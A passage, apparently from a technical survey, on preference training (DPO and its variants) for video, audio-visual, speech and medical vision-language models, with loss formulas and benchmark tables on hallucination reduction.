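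TEMPLE also reverses the usual order of training by applying DPO before supervised fine-tuning on 60,000 examples. Li, Li and colleagues argue that a model should learn to connect words with events before it practises a wide range of instructions. Qwen2-VL could already follow instructions, so this fine-tuning is an additional round. In their comparison, applying DPO first gave better results on all three benchmarks than applying it last.

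The gains from TEMPLE are small. On Vinoground, a test of fine distinctions in time, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 23.7 originally, 23.6 after fine-tuning alone and 26.3 with TEMPLE. The corresponding scores on Video-MME were 60.4, 60.7 and 61.0. Compared with fine-tuning alone, the 2-billion-parameter version gained nothing on Vinoground and only half a point on Video-MME. The pairs also transferred poorly to another model. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's Vinoground score fell from 31.3 to 28.7 after fine-tuning alone, and to 27.5 when it was trained on pairs from Qwen2-VL-7B.

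### When the question does not depend on order

Shuffling is riskier in an input pair. Suppose the question about the door clip asks for the door's colour, and the answer is "green". That answer is still correct after the frames are shuffled, or after some are removed if the remaining ones show the door. *PaMi-VDPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls such clips "false-rejected".

The updates that raise and lower the probability of "green" largely cancel, as they do for any detail that both inputs share, so the margin stays near 0. The pair's weight therefore stays near its starting value of 0.5 while the weights of useful pairs fall, which gives false-rejected clips more relative influence as training goes on. The policy can still lower the loss by learning to recognise shuffled videos, but it then learns to make a correct answer less likely for those videos.

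Ding and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o pick 3,000 training questions about time. Training on these questions with shuffled clips as the rejected inputs reduced hallucination without harming general ability. With 3,000 randomly selected questions, the same shuffling lowered scores on general tests and made the loss less stable.

Other kinds of damage have drawbacks too. Using a different clip from the same long video raised the score on VideoHallucer, a test of video hallucination, by 3.5 points but lowered general scores by 1.1. Unrelated videos were so easy to reject that the model learned little from them.

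PaMi-VDPO avoids sorting the questions by using two damaged clips for each one. One is usually a different part of the same video and the other is a shuffled version. With $s(m)$ for the answer's implicit reward given clip $m$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(s(m_w) - \alpha_1 s(m_1) - \alpha_2 s(m_2)\big), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{d_i}}{e^{d_1} + e^{d_2}}.$$

Here $d_i$ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the model's output changes when it receives damaged clip $i$ instead of the original. For the question about colour, shuffling changes the output little, so the other damaged clip gets more weight. The divergence can't exceed $\log 2$. If $d_i$ is an average over tokens, each $\alpha_i$ lies between one third and two thirds, so a false-rejected clip has less influence but still gets at least a third of the weight.

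Ding and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision on about 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples, which need no rejected answers. For the DPO baseline, GPT-4o judged answers the model wrote from damaged videos. The last column gives the average score on three general video tests. Higher is better in every column.

| Training | VideoHallucer | EventHallusion | General |
|---|---|---|---|
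| None | 48.5 | 47.3 | 67.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 50.1 | 48.4 | 68.0 |
| DPO on answer pairs | 51.2 | 50.8 | 67.6 |
| Plain input pairs | 51.1 | 50.0 | 65.9 |
| PaMi-VDPO | 53.8 | 53.2 | 68.2 |

Most of the improvement on VideoHallucer comes from using two different clips. With equal weights, the gain was 4.6 points, compared with 5.3 for the full method. The weighting mattered more for general ability, where it raised the gain from 0.4 to 1.2 points.

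Questions that don't depend on order seem to be common, even in tests of video understanding. In *Video-HOCA* (2026), a test of physical anomalies, a 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model did about as well with 16 shuffled frames as with ordered ones on two kinds of task, but clearly worse on a third. For tasks that required reasoning, the model needed more than one frame, even where the order didn't matter.

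Shuffling works well when the questions concern order. Liang and colleagues added input pairs, and pairs with misleading text in the question, to the LLaVA-Hound data. They tested LLaVA-OneVision on rearranged videos, asking each question four times with the options in different positions and counting it as correct only if the model was right at least three times. The model scored 8.8% before DPO and 9.6% after plain DPO. With the added pairs, it scored 13.7% when the rejected videos were cropped, 14.3% when some of their frames were blank and 16.6% when their frames were shuffled.

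Another solution is to decide in advance how each change should affect the answer. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method in which DeepSeek-R1 sorts the training questions by how changes in space and time should affect their answers. The method uses reinforcement learning, but the same sorting could be used for input pairs in DPO.

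### Labels for events, objects and times

VistaDPO relies on human labels. Huang, Chen and colleagues annotated 3,878 videos by hand, marking when the relevant event happens and where the important objects are. The dataset has 7,200 questions, each with a chosen answer and two kinds of rejected answer. One kind fits the video but gets an action, a place or the order wrong, while the other has nothing to do with the video. The loss also compares inputs at three levels:

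- **Whole video:** the right video against an unrelated one.
- **Event:** the segment in which the event happens against another segment.
- **Object:** a key frame against the same frame with the important object masked.

For the door clip, the event-level pair could contrast the seconds when the door moves with seconds when nobody touches it. The object-level pair would hide the door. Another term works on individual words.

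On VideoHallucer, Video-LLaVA scored 17.8% before training and 54.3% with the full method. LLaVA-Hound-DPO scored 29.5%, but plain DPO on the new dataset reached 38.1%, so a good part of the difference comes from the data. Adding the second kind of rejected answer raised the score to 39.8%. Whole-video pairs then raised it to 46.6%, event pairs to 49.4%, and the object and word terms together to 54.3%. For PLLaVA, another 7-billion-parameter video model, the full method raised the score from 38.1% to 57.8%.

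The whole-video pairs added more than the event pairs, although Ding and colleagues found that unrelated videos helped little. Different starting models may explain the discrepancy. Video-LLaVA correctly answered 95.1% of VideoHallucer's basic questions but only 20.3% of those about hallucinated content, which suggests that it agreed with almost anything. An easy comparison may be enough to correct that tendency. LLaVA-OneVision started at 60.8% on the questions about hallucinated content.

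The VistaDPO paper also claims that reversed videos work much better than random ones for the whole-video pairs (67.2% against 54.3%). But the default method, which uses random videos, has exactly these scores on EventHallusion and VideoHallucer, so the comparison probably mixes results from the two tests.

Zeng, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Factorized Learning for Temporally Grounded Video-Language Models*, make pairs about exact times. They create the rejected answer by editing a correct one, for example by shifting the time of an event, deleting an event or merging two. If a door is open from second 3 to second 7, the rejected answer might give seconds 5 to 9. They don't use answers written from a damaged video because, they argue, such an answer can be as good as the chosen one, and its errors can't be known in advance.

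Their 3.8-billion-parameter model estimates for each frame $t$ the probability $p_t$ that it belongs to the event. The probability of a whole interval from $a$ to $b$ is then

$$\prod_{t \in [a, b]} p_t \prod_{t \notin [a, b]} (1 - p_t),$$

and its logarithm joins the log-probability of the words in the loss. A larger error in time affects more frames, whereas in ordinary text any wrong time may differ from the right one by a single token. The loss has no reference model, so it isn't strictly DPO. This preference training raised the average F1 score for locating events from 39.5 to 42.3. In a task that also requires descriptions, F1 rose from 35.0 to 37.5, but the similarity of the descriptions to the correct ones only from 21.2 to 21.8.

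### Generated clips that differ only in the action

Cropping and shuffling can't turn one action into another. Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues (2026), in *CounterVid*, therefore generate new videos:

1. They take a frame from a real clip, and Claude proposes several actions that could follow. From a frame with a half-open door, someone might push it wide open or pull it shut.
2. An image editor creates the last frame of each action, and Claude checks the result.
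3. A video generator fills in about three seconds between the first and last frames.

All clips from one starting frame show the same scene. For a question about the action, the rejected answer or video comes from another of these clips. For a question about order, the method joins several clips and rearranges either the clips or the list of actions in the answer. Both orders contain the same clips, so the missing normalising term should be small, as with edited images.

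The dataset has 26,167 pairs, of which 70% are input pairs and 30% are answer pairs. MixDPO, the training method, adds the two losses with equal weight. Generating the data took about 3,000 GPU-hours and $60 in fees for Claude. In a human check of 300 test examples, 87.8% had a correct label, 5.4% had a wrong one, and the rest were ambiguous.

The first two columns show results on CounterVid's own test set, first the average over all tasks and then the score for putting a list of actions in order. The other two show results on existing tests. VidHalluc's score here covers only the order of events. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

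| Model | Training | Average | Ordering | VidHalluc | VideoHallucer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | None | 57.8 | 16.5 | 82.7 | 54.1 |
| | Answer pairs only | 63.9 | 37.1 | 87.8 | 55.1 |
| | PaMi-VDPO | 47.5 | 13.4 | 83.0 | 55.1 |
| | MixDPO | 66.2 | 43.8 | 90.5 | 55.7 |
| InternVL3 9B | None | 53.8 | 13.2 | 39.3 | 54.6 |
| | Answer pairs only | 72.0 | 56.4 | 83.5 | 59.5 |
| | PaMi-VDPO | 54.5 | 14.9 | 65.7 | 50.7 |
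| | MixDPO | 74.0 | 61.3 | 88.8 | 58.9 |

Answer pairs alone account for most of the improvement. Adding input pairs helps mainly with order, raising scores by 5 to 7 points on the ordering task and 3 to 5 on VidHalluc. Across four existing hallucination tests and three models, MixDPO beat answer pairs alone in eight of twelve comparisons and tied in one. With a 14-billion-parameter InternVL3, MixDPO's lead on CounterVid's own test shrank from 2.0 points to 0.6.

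PaMi-VDPO may look worse here than it should. Poppi and colleagues used cropped and shuffled clips as the rejected videos, whereas the original method uses another part of the same video in preference to a crop. In a three-second clip of a single action, removing up to a fifth of the picture will often leave the action recognisable, and shuffling may too, so many of the rejected clips were probably false-rejected.

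The value of $\beta$ made about as much difference as adding the input pairs. Poppi and colleagues set it to 0.7, well above the usual 0.1. Lowering it to 0.5 raised Qwen2.5-VL's average from 66.2% to 68.0%, and raising it to 1.0 lowered the average to 63.8%. Changing the share of input pairs from 50% to 90% moved the average by only half a point.

The models mostly kept their general ability, and all three scored within 0.1 points of their original Video-MME results. One exception was matching captions to videos in TempCompass, a test of temporal understanding, where InternVL3's score fell from 76.7% to 69.5%. Training on answer pairs alone also lowered it, to 70.7%, so the input pairs are probably not the main cause.

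The joined clips are also simpler than real events. Each clip begins with the same frame, so the door jumps back to half-open before the second action. A model can learn to list such clips in order without learning how one event leads to the next.

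## Audio, and models that both see and hear

A recording can replace the image in the DPO loss without changing the formula. The practical difficulties are judging answers about sounds and making a rejected recording. Models that receive a video with its soundtrack have a further problem, because they can often guess the sound from the picture.

### A judge that reads a transcript

Mistral trained Voxtral Mini (4.7 billion parameters) and Voxtral Small (24.3 billion), which take speech and write text. *Voxtral* (2025) compares ordinary DPO on fixed pairs with online DPO, in which the current policy writes two answers to each example during training and a judge ranks them. The online pairs therefore always consist of answers the policy might give.

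Mistral replaces the recording with its transcript and scores both answers with a text reward model. LLaVA-Hound-DPO used captions in a similar way for video, but a transcript records a speech much more fully than a caption describes a video. With a transcript, the reward model can detect an invented quotation, a missed point or a badly written answer.

A reward model that reads only a transcript can't detect anything the transcript leaves out. Suppose a caller says "that's just great" in a bitter voice, and the question is whether she is satisfied. One answer is yes, and the other is that she sounds annoyed. The words alone support the first answer, so the reward model may well score it higher. DPO would then teach the policy to ignore a tone of voice that is present in its input. Most transcripts also omit a siren in the background and the speaker's accent. If the transcript contains an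 error, a correct answer can look like a hallucination to the reward model.

Mistral tested the models on its own questions about recordings. A language model judged each answer ten times, and the figures after ± are standard deviations over these rounds. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words per 100 words when the model transcribes short English recordings, so lower is better.

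| Model | Training | Helpful answers (%) | Grade (0 to 5) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini | Fine-tuning only | 83.5 ± 2.2 | 3.92 ± 0.04 | 6.77 |
| Mini | Offline DPO | 84.9 ± 3.2 | 3.92 ± 0.08 | 6.78 |
| Mini | Online DPO | 85.6 ± 3.8 | 4.08 ± 0.07 | 6.79 |
| Small | Fine-tuning only | 86.6 ± 1.0 | 4.16 ± 0.03 | 6.31 |
| Small | Offline DPO | 87.3 ± 1.7 | 4.19 ± 0.04 | 6.32 |
| Small | Online DPO | 88.3 ± 2.0 | 4.38 ± 0.06 | 6.50 |

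The share of helpful answers rose by about 2 points with online DPO, which is no more than the typical variation between rounds of judging. The effect on grades was clearer, as online DPO raised them by 0.16 and 0.22 while offline DPO hardly changed them. But the judge also works from a transcript, so this test can't show whether the models became worse at using tone or background sounds. Voxtral Small became slightly worse at transcription, so Mistral released it without preference training. Mistral released Mini with online DPO.

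### Damaging the sound

Cosgrove and colleagues applied mDPO's three-part loss (answer pairs, input pairs and an anchor term) to Qwen2-Audio, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They made the rejected recordings by silencing the whole clip, playing it backwards, adding random noise, blanking out short stretches, or removing some frequency bands.

The experiments used two datasets. DCASE has multiple-choice questions about soundscapes, some of them about order and timing, and the rejected answer is a randomly chosen wrong option. AH Existence has yes-or-no questions about whether a sound occurs in a clip, and each clip mixes three sounds over a background. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

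| Rejected recording | DCASE | DCASE, order and timing only | AH Existence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 56.0 | 39.2 | 55.6 |
| Silence | 66.7 | 43.1 | 81.3 |
| Backwards | 67.1 | 44.1 | 83.0 |
| Noise | 67.4 | 43.8 | 81.2 |
| Missing stretches | 66.6 | 39.5 | – |
| Missing frequencies | 67.3 | 43.4 | 79.2 |
| Backwards, noise and missing frequencies | 70.0 | 43.8 | – |

The gains are large, but the input pairs seem to account for little of them. Accuracy on DCASE's validation questions rose from 56.0% before training to 71.4% with the full loss, and to 68.9% without the input pairs. Removing the answer pairs lowered accuracy by only one point. The anchor term, which acts much like fine-tuning here, mattered most. Plain fine-tuning might have produced most of the improvement, but Cosgrove and colleagues did not run it on the same questions.

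This would also explain why the kind of damage made so little difference on DCASE, where the five single methods are within a point of each other. Combining three kinds of damage did better, but it also tripled the training set. The value of $\beta$ mattered more than the choice of damage. Accuracy on the validation questions was 64.4% at 0.05 and 71.4% at 0.2, the best of the five values tested.

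Questions about order and timing remained hard. Two of the leading teams in the DCASE competition, which trained on additional data, scored 60.4% and 62.6% on these questions.

Silence is also a poor rejected recording for some questions in AH Existence. If the question is whether there is a siren and the correct answer is "no", that answer is also correct for a silent clip. The pair is then false-rejected, like a shuffled video in a question about colour, and the loss penalises a correct answer. The test contains ordinary clips, so it wouldn't show whether the model had become worse at recognising silence.

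### Simulated errors in speech recognition

Speech recognition has a correct answer for every recording, so preference pairs can be made without a judge. *Enhancing Audiovisual Speech Recognition through Bifocal Preference Optimization* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to train a model that transcribes the speech in a video from the sound and four frames. The frames can help when words are unclear. In one of the paper's examples, someone in a kitchen says "We use the cherry tomatoes", and the model without preference training writes "We use the chair to mirror."

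"Bifocal" refers to the use of both input pairs and answer pairs. For the input pairs, Wu and colleagues either masked the important words in the sound and added noise, or flipped the frames, which makes any writing in them harder to read. For the answer pairs, ChatGPT put typical errors into the correct transcript:

- **Similar sounds:** "marble bases" becomes "marble vases".
- **Casual speech:** "gonna" becomes "going to".
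- **Ignoring the picture:** ChatGPT receives a caption of the video and replaces words that the picture should have made clear.

The loss is the sum of the DPO losses for each kind of pair, with $\beta = 0.1$. The table shows word error rates for the smaller of the two models. How2 contains instructional videos, VisSpeech contains clips whose speech closely matches the picture, and Ego4D contains noisy recordings of daily life.

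| Rejected examples | How2 | VisSpeech | Ego4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 10.5 | 15.8 | 59.9 |
| Masked sound | 9.4 | 15.7 | 59.2 |
| Flipped frames | 9.7 | 15.5 | 59.3 |
| Cropped frames | 12.1 | 15.7 | 61.5 |
| Similar sounds | 9.5 | 15.8 | 59.8 |
| Casual speech | 10.8 | 16.1 | 59.0 |
| Ignoring the picture | 9.7 | 15.6 | 59.3 |
| Mixture of all except crops | 9.3 | 15.6 | 59.2 |

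Masked sound alone gave almost all of the mixture's gain. Cropped frames made the model worse on two of the three datasets. Wu and colleagues suggest that a crop often keeps the useful parts of the picture. The soundtrack is also intact in these pairs, so the transcript is usually still correct, and the model learns to give a correct transcript a lower probability.

Preference training lowered the error rate by less than one point on datasets other than How2, which also supplied the training data. Adding video frames lowered it far more on Ego4D. The version of the model that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on sound alone had an error rate of 70.6%, compared with 59.9% for the version with frames.

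### When the picture gives away the sound

A model that receives both a picture and a soundtrack may use one to answer questions about the other. For example, it may report a bark because there is a dog in the picture, even if the dog is silent. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) found that these models mostly favour vision and neglect audio. In *Don't Let the Video Speak*, Baid, Xue and Grauman (2026) measured the effect with AVHBench, a set of yes-or-no questions about either the picture or the sound, where the other may be misleading. On questions about sounds, giving the model more video frames lowered its accuracy from 76.8% to 74.0%. On questions about the picture, adding the soundtrack did not cause a similar drop.

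Ordinary answer pairs don't correct this, for the same reason they let a model ignore an image. Suppose the clip shows a barking dog, the chosen answer is "A dog is barking" and the rejected one is "A cat is meowing". The policy can lower the loss by predicting a bark whenever the picture shows a dog, which makes it more likely to hallucinate barking when the dog is silent. The same shortcut works for an input pair whose rejected clip differs in both picture and soundtrack. If only the soundtrack differs, the policy has to use the sound to lower the loss.

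### Adding noise to one medium at a time

*OmniDPO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes separate input pairs for the picture and the soundtrack. Its data consist of 9,141 pairs from 1,076 videos. For the answer pairs, Qwen2-Audio first describes the soundtrack in words. Qwen2.5-VL, which can't take sound, then answers a question about the video twice, with the description for the chosen answer and without it for the rejected one.

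For the input pairs, the answer is always the chosen one, and the rejected input has random noise in either the video or the soundtrack. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \lambda_V \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{video}} + \lambda_A \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{audio}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{video}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{audio}}$ have the same form as the input-pair loss for images. Chen and colleagues set both weights $\lambda$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0.1.

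The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that takes text, images, video and sound. The first two columns give accuracy on AVHBench. The last column comes from CMM, another hallucination test, and gives the share of questions about absent sounds that the model correctly answers with "no".

| Training | AVHBench, sounds | AVHBench, picture | CMM, absent sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6 | 74.1 | 78.0 |
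| Answer pairs only | 68.7 | 71.7 | 79.5 |
| Audio input pairs only | 76.7 | 80.9 | 82.5 |
| Video input pairs only | 66.3 | 82.4 | 63.0 |
| All three | 77.5 | 84.4 | 83.5 |

Audio input pairs alone produce almost all of the gain on questions about sounds. Video input pairs alone lower the CMM score by 15 points, probably because the policy can reduce the video loss by relying more on the picture for everything, even information it should take from the audio. Anyone who adds input pairs for one medium should therefore test the other as well.

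Part of the improvement comes from a weaker tendency to answer "yes". Qwen2.5-Omni answered "yes" to 81% of AVHBench's questions about sounds before training and 67% afterwards. MiniCPM-o, which did not have this strong tendency, improved less, with its accuracy on these questions rising from 72.8% to 76.7%.

OmniDPO did less well on the CMM category closest to the dog problem, in which the picture suggests something that isn't there. Qwen2.5-Omni correctly rejected 56.5% of these suggestions before training, 63.5% after training with OmniDPO and 66.0% after training on answer pairs alone.

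Adding noise has a weakness. Even if it makes the bark in the dog video inaudible, the dog is still in the picture, so "A dog is barking" is still a reasonable guess. The policy can learn to lower that answer's probability whenever the audio contains static, without learning what to do with a clean recording of a silent dog. The answer pairs also have a weakness, because Qwen2.5-VL may infer the bark from the picture alone, in which case both answers mention it.

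### Swapping the soundtrack

Baid and colleagues instead create clips in which the picture and the sound do not match. They call their method audio-contrastive preference optimisation (ACPO). Huang and colleagues use the same abbreviation for an unrelated asymmetric loss.

The method starts with 5,000 video clips and captions that describe both picture and sound. GPT-5 splits each caption into a visual caption and a sound caption. The method then replaces a clip's soundtrack with one from another clip, so a video of a dog barking in a yard might have the sound of rain.

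**The answer pair** uses the picture of the dog from the first clip and the sound of rain from the second, and the question is what the model hears. The chosen answer is the second clip's sound caption, "Rain is falling", and the rejected answer is the first clip's visual caption, "A dog stands in a yard". Suppose the reference model gives these answers log-probabilities of −14 and −8, and training changes them to −10 and −12. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (4 + 4) = 0.8$, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.371.

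Without the swap, the chosen answer would have been "A dog is barking", which the policy could have learned from the picture. The swap prevents this, but the rejected answer describes a sight rather than a false sound, so the policy can still learn that a question about hearing calls for a sentence about a sound, without using the audio. If the hallucination "A dog is barking" also gains 4 in log-probability, from −6 to −2, its probability rises from 0.25% to 14% even though the loss has improved.

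**The input pair** prevents this. It uses the full caption, "A dog stands in a yard and barks", and compares the original soundtrack with the rain. The picture of the dog is the same on both sides. A policy that ignores the sound has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.693, whatever it has learned about dogs or about questions. Suppose the reference model gives the caption a log-probability of −15 with the bark and −16 with the rain, and training changes these to −13 and −19. The log-ratios are then +2 and −3, the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474. The updates for "dog" and "yard" largely cancel because the picture supports both words either way, so most of the change falls on "barks". (As in other input pairs, the two sides have different normalising terms, which the loss leaves out.)

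The experiments fit this account. When Baid and colleagues trained on each kind of pair separately, answer pairs with a swapped soundtrack gave better results than those without one. Answer pairs worked best when the new soundtrack was very different from what the picture suggests, while input pairs worked best when it was similar, as expected of hard negatives. Training on input pairs alone made the model rely too much on sound, and its accuracy on questions about the picture fell below its level before training.

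The full method mixes these pairs with OmniDPO's in a 60:40 ratio. Baid and colleagues applied it to the 7-billion-parameter Video-LLaMA2 with $\beta = 0.1$ and trained only the audio connector, which took about three hours on one GPU. In the table, the CMM column covers the category in which the picture is misleading. The last two columns give CIDEr scores, which measure how closely the model's descriptions of sounds match reference captions, for original clips and for clips with a swapped soundtrack. Higher scores are better in every column.

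| Training | AVHBench, sounds | AVHBench, picture | CMM, misleading picture | Sound captions, original | Sound captions, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0 | 77.2 | 64.5 | 27.9 | 13.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 76.2 | 77.9 | 71.5 | 31.3 | 16.9 |
| DPO | 76.0 | 77.5 | 72.0 | 27.6 | 16.5 |
| OmniDPO | 78.4 | 78.7 | 77.5 | 33.0 | 18.9 |
| Audio-contrastive | 79.9 | 77.7 | 82.0 | 43.6 | 30.6 |

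The audio-contrastive method scores best on every measure of sound, though it leads OmniDPO by only 1.5 points on AVHBench. Its gain in captions is much larger, but some of that probably comes from practice, since only this method trains the model on captions that describe nothing but sounds, as the test requires.

Supervised fine-tuning alone, on captions for swapped clips, left accuracy on sounds at 74.0% and lowered accuracy on the picture from 77.2% to 64.3%, so the contrast between right and wrong combinations evidently matters.

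Greater use of sound slightly lowered accuracy on CMM questions where the sound is misleading, from 85.0% to 83.5%. Baid and colleagues point out that a model that ignores sound can't be misled by it, so the original score was partly undeserved. Models still have trouble with very short sounds, and in one example every model missed the clink of a coin behind a voice.

The comparison with OmniDPO may depend on the model and on how much of it is trained. On Qwen2.5-Omni, Baid and colleagues' audio-contrastive method raised accuracy on AVHBench's questions about sounds from 66.7% to 69.3%, while Chen and colleagues reported a rise from 67.6% to 77.5% for OmniDPO. Chen and colleagues updated all of the model's weights, whereas Baid and colleagues trained only the sound connector and low-rank adapters, so these results don't show which preference pairs are better.

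*MoD-DPO* (Chaubey, Pang and Soleymani, 2026) adds a condition that both methods lack. Its loss rewards the model for changing its output when the relevant medium is damaged, and also for keeping its output stable when the irrelevant medium is damaged. For example, blurring the picture should not change the answer to a question about what the dog sounds like.

### When the answer is speech

Some models also reply in speech. *Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025) describes one with 130 billion parameters, built by the Chinese company StepFun. Its answers alternate between 10 text tokens and 15 audio tokens, and a separate network turns the audio tokens into sound. The text tokens help keep the spoken answer coherent.

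When StepFun applied DPO to all the tokens, the text and the speech no longer matched properly. The developers suspected that DPO had damaged the model's ability to produce speech, so they left the audio tokens out of the loss. The log-ratio of an answer becomes

$$\sum_{t \in \text{text}} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

They call this masked loss mDPO, but it is unrelated to the mDPO of Wang and colleagues. The audio tokens still appear among the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$, so they influence the probabilities of later text.

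In the ordinary loss, 15 of the 25 terms in each block would come from audio tokens. If one answer is better because of what it says, most of the audio terms reflect incidental differences in how a voice pronounced it, and training on them adds noise. Masking treats the audio tokens as if the policy and the reference model gave them the same probabilities. This is true at the start of training but becomes less accurate as the shared weights change, and the masked loss does not prevent the speech from drifting.

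StepFun does not report scores for training with and without the mask. The final model is a weighted average of three versions, and the DPO version's weight is only 1/11, so the model's good ratings from human listeners are weak evidence about the masked loss. *WavAlign* (2026) describes a general form of the idea, in which the developer chooses the token positions that preference training may affect.

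Audio tokens needn't always be left out. *Voxtral TTS* (2026) applies DPO to the speech produced by a Mistral model that reads text aloud in a given voice. The model generates several versions of each text, and automatic measures of word errors, similarity to the voice, loudness and sound quality determine which are chosen and which are rejected. Here the model should learn the differences between the chosen and rejected recordings.

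For each short slice of sound, the model first picks one token that mainly carries the content. Mistral trains this choice with the ordinary DPO loss, with $\beta = 0.1$. A second network then generates the acoustic detail by a method related to diffusion, so its loss compares squared errors, with $\beta = 0.5$. This part was sensitive, and Mistral used a very low learning rate. Mistral also stopped after one pass through the data because longer training made the voice more robotic.

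DPO lowered the word error rate in eight of nine languages, from 4.08% to 0.83% in German and from 5.01% to 3.22% in French. In Hindi it rose from 3.39% to 4.99%, although an automatic measure of speech naturalness improved more in Hindi than in any other language.

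## Measured gains, and comparison with other training methods

Most results so far come from the developers of each method, who also chose the tests and the methods to compare against. There is a more independent comparison for medical models. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested nine versions of DPO under the same conditions and found that supervised fine-tuning often did about as well.

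### Nine versions of DPO on medical images

Kim and colleagues used two open medical models with about 7 billion parameters, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. They drew 10,000 instructions from each model's own training data and used them for both fine-tuning and DPO. Eight of the nine versions adapt general methods to medicine:

- **Different answers:** GPT-4o plants errors in the good answer, or the model writes the rejected answer from a noisy image. Each of these comes with and without an added fine-tuning loss. In a fifth version, IRPO, the model writes 20 answers, and the pair consists of those closest to and furthest from the good answer in wording.
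- **Different images:** The rejected image has noise everywhere, or only in the medically important region.
- **Both:** mDPO, and MMedPO, which its developers designed for medicine.

The tests were 8,231 questions about scans and pathology slides, 164 images to caption, and 1,031 chest X-rays to report on. For captions and reports, a language model split the reference text into single statements and checked which ones the generated text supported or contradicted. The table shows accuracy on the questions, the share of statements that captions contradicted (lower is better), and the share that reports covered (higher is better), all as percentages.

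| Training | LLaVA-Med: questions | Captions, contradicted | Reports, covered | HuatuoGPT: questions | Captions, contradicted | Reports, covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 | 19.6 | 15.8 | 49.1 | 29.6 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 41.0 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 51.9 | 27.2 | 21.9 |
| Planted errors | 41.3 | 13.9 | 11.0 | 53.2 | 26.9 | 22.3 |
| Planted errors, fine-tuning loss | 42.0 | 19.2 | 13.1 | 51.7 | 28.8 | 22.4 |
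| Answers from noisy images | 39.0 | 11.6 | 17.7 | 51.1 | 25.9 | 22.5 |
| Answers from noisy images, fine-tuning loss | 40.6 | 21.2 | 13.1 | 52.4 | 25.0 | 22.1 |
| IRPO | 39.0 | 19.8 | 18.3 | 52.7 | 26.8 | 22.1 |
| Noise everywhere | 40.0 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 49.6 | 24.7 | 22.8 |
| Noise in one region | 41.0 | 11.4 | 11.3 | 52.4 | 28.5 | 22.2 |
| mDPO | 41.9 | 20.6 | 12.8 | 50.9 | 25.2 | 21.5 |
| MMedPO | 40.1 | 12.8 | 10.8 | 51.8 | 26.9 | 22.1 |

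On the questions, all 18 DPO runs beat the untrained model, but only seven beat fine-tuning, and one tied. Kim and colleagues conclude that much of DPO's benefit may come from the extra training rather than the preferences.

That conclusion fits the results for question answering better than those for the longer tasks, captioning and report writing. DPO's captions contradicted the reference less often than the fine-tuned model's in 14 of the 18 runs, and its reports covered more in 16. Many of these differences are small, though, and the comparison overstates DPO's benefit for LLaVA-Med's reports, because fine-tuning had made that model much worse at writing them. Seven of its nine DPO versions also scored below the original model's 15.8%.

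DPO was also more sensitive to the length of training. After a fourth pass through the data, all nine DPO versions of LLaVA-Med answered fewer questions correctly than the untrained model, while the fine-tuned model's accuracy held steady. HuatuoGPT-Vision showed no such drop.

### The visual errors that remained

A physician and a medical student then checked LLaVA-Med's answers for 80 of the images, 40 for each task. They counted an error as severe if it could mislead a diagnosis. Each cell gives the percentage of answers with severe errors, then the percentage with only minor ones.

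| Training | Captions | Reports |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 / 7.5 | 82.5 / 15.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 85.0 / 15.0 | 77.5 / 17.5 |
| Planted errors | 50.0 / 30.0 | 57.5 / 35.0 |
| MMedPO | 67.5 / 17.5 | 60.0 / 35.0 |

Here DPO clearly did better than fine-tuning, although most of the improvement came from severe errors becoming minor ones. Even the best version severely misread half of the images when captioning them. The remaining mistakes were basic, such as taking a pathology slide for an ordinary photograph, or confusing left with right or an arm with a leg. With planted errors, captions that misidentified the type of image fell from 11 to 5, but those that named the wrong body part rose from 6 to 11. Reports that located a finding too vaguely ("right lung" instead of "right lower lobe") rose from 9 to 22. Fine-tuning had much the same effect on these last two errors.

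Kim and colleagues then built 10,000 pairs around these mistakes. For example, if an answer mentions the right lung, GPT-4o creates the rejected answer by changing "right" to "left" and leaving the rest alone. The rejected image is a similar one with the finding on the left. LLaVA-Med's accuracy on the questions rose to 45.5% with answer pairs, 45.6% with input pairs and 45.4% with mDPO's combined loss. The best earlier version had reached 42.0%.

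With such pairs, the choice of loss made almost no difference, so the gain must come from the data. Precise location improved most in relative terms, from 14.9% correct for the best earlier version to 20.8%. The same keyword lists were used to select the training pairs and to sort the test questions by error type, but the overall gain doesn't depend on that sorting. Kim and colleagues did not fine-tune on the chosen answers alone from the new set, so part of the gain may come from better examples and not from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. They also didn't repeat the expert evaluation.

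### InternVL's mixed preference optimisation

Preference training can also target reasoning. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that models trained with plain DPO on a large dataset sometimes repeated themselves or gave nonsensical explanations. Their method for the InternVL models, mixed preference optimisation (MPO), adds two terms:

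$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MPO}} = w_p\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + w_q\big[-\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \delta) - \log \sigma(\delta - \hat r_l)\big] + w_g\left[-\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid m, q)}{|y_w|}\right].$$

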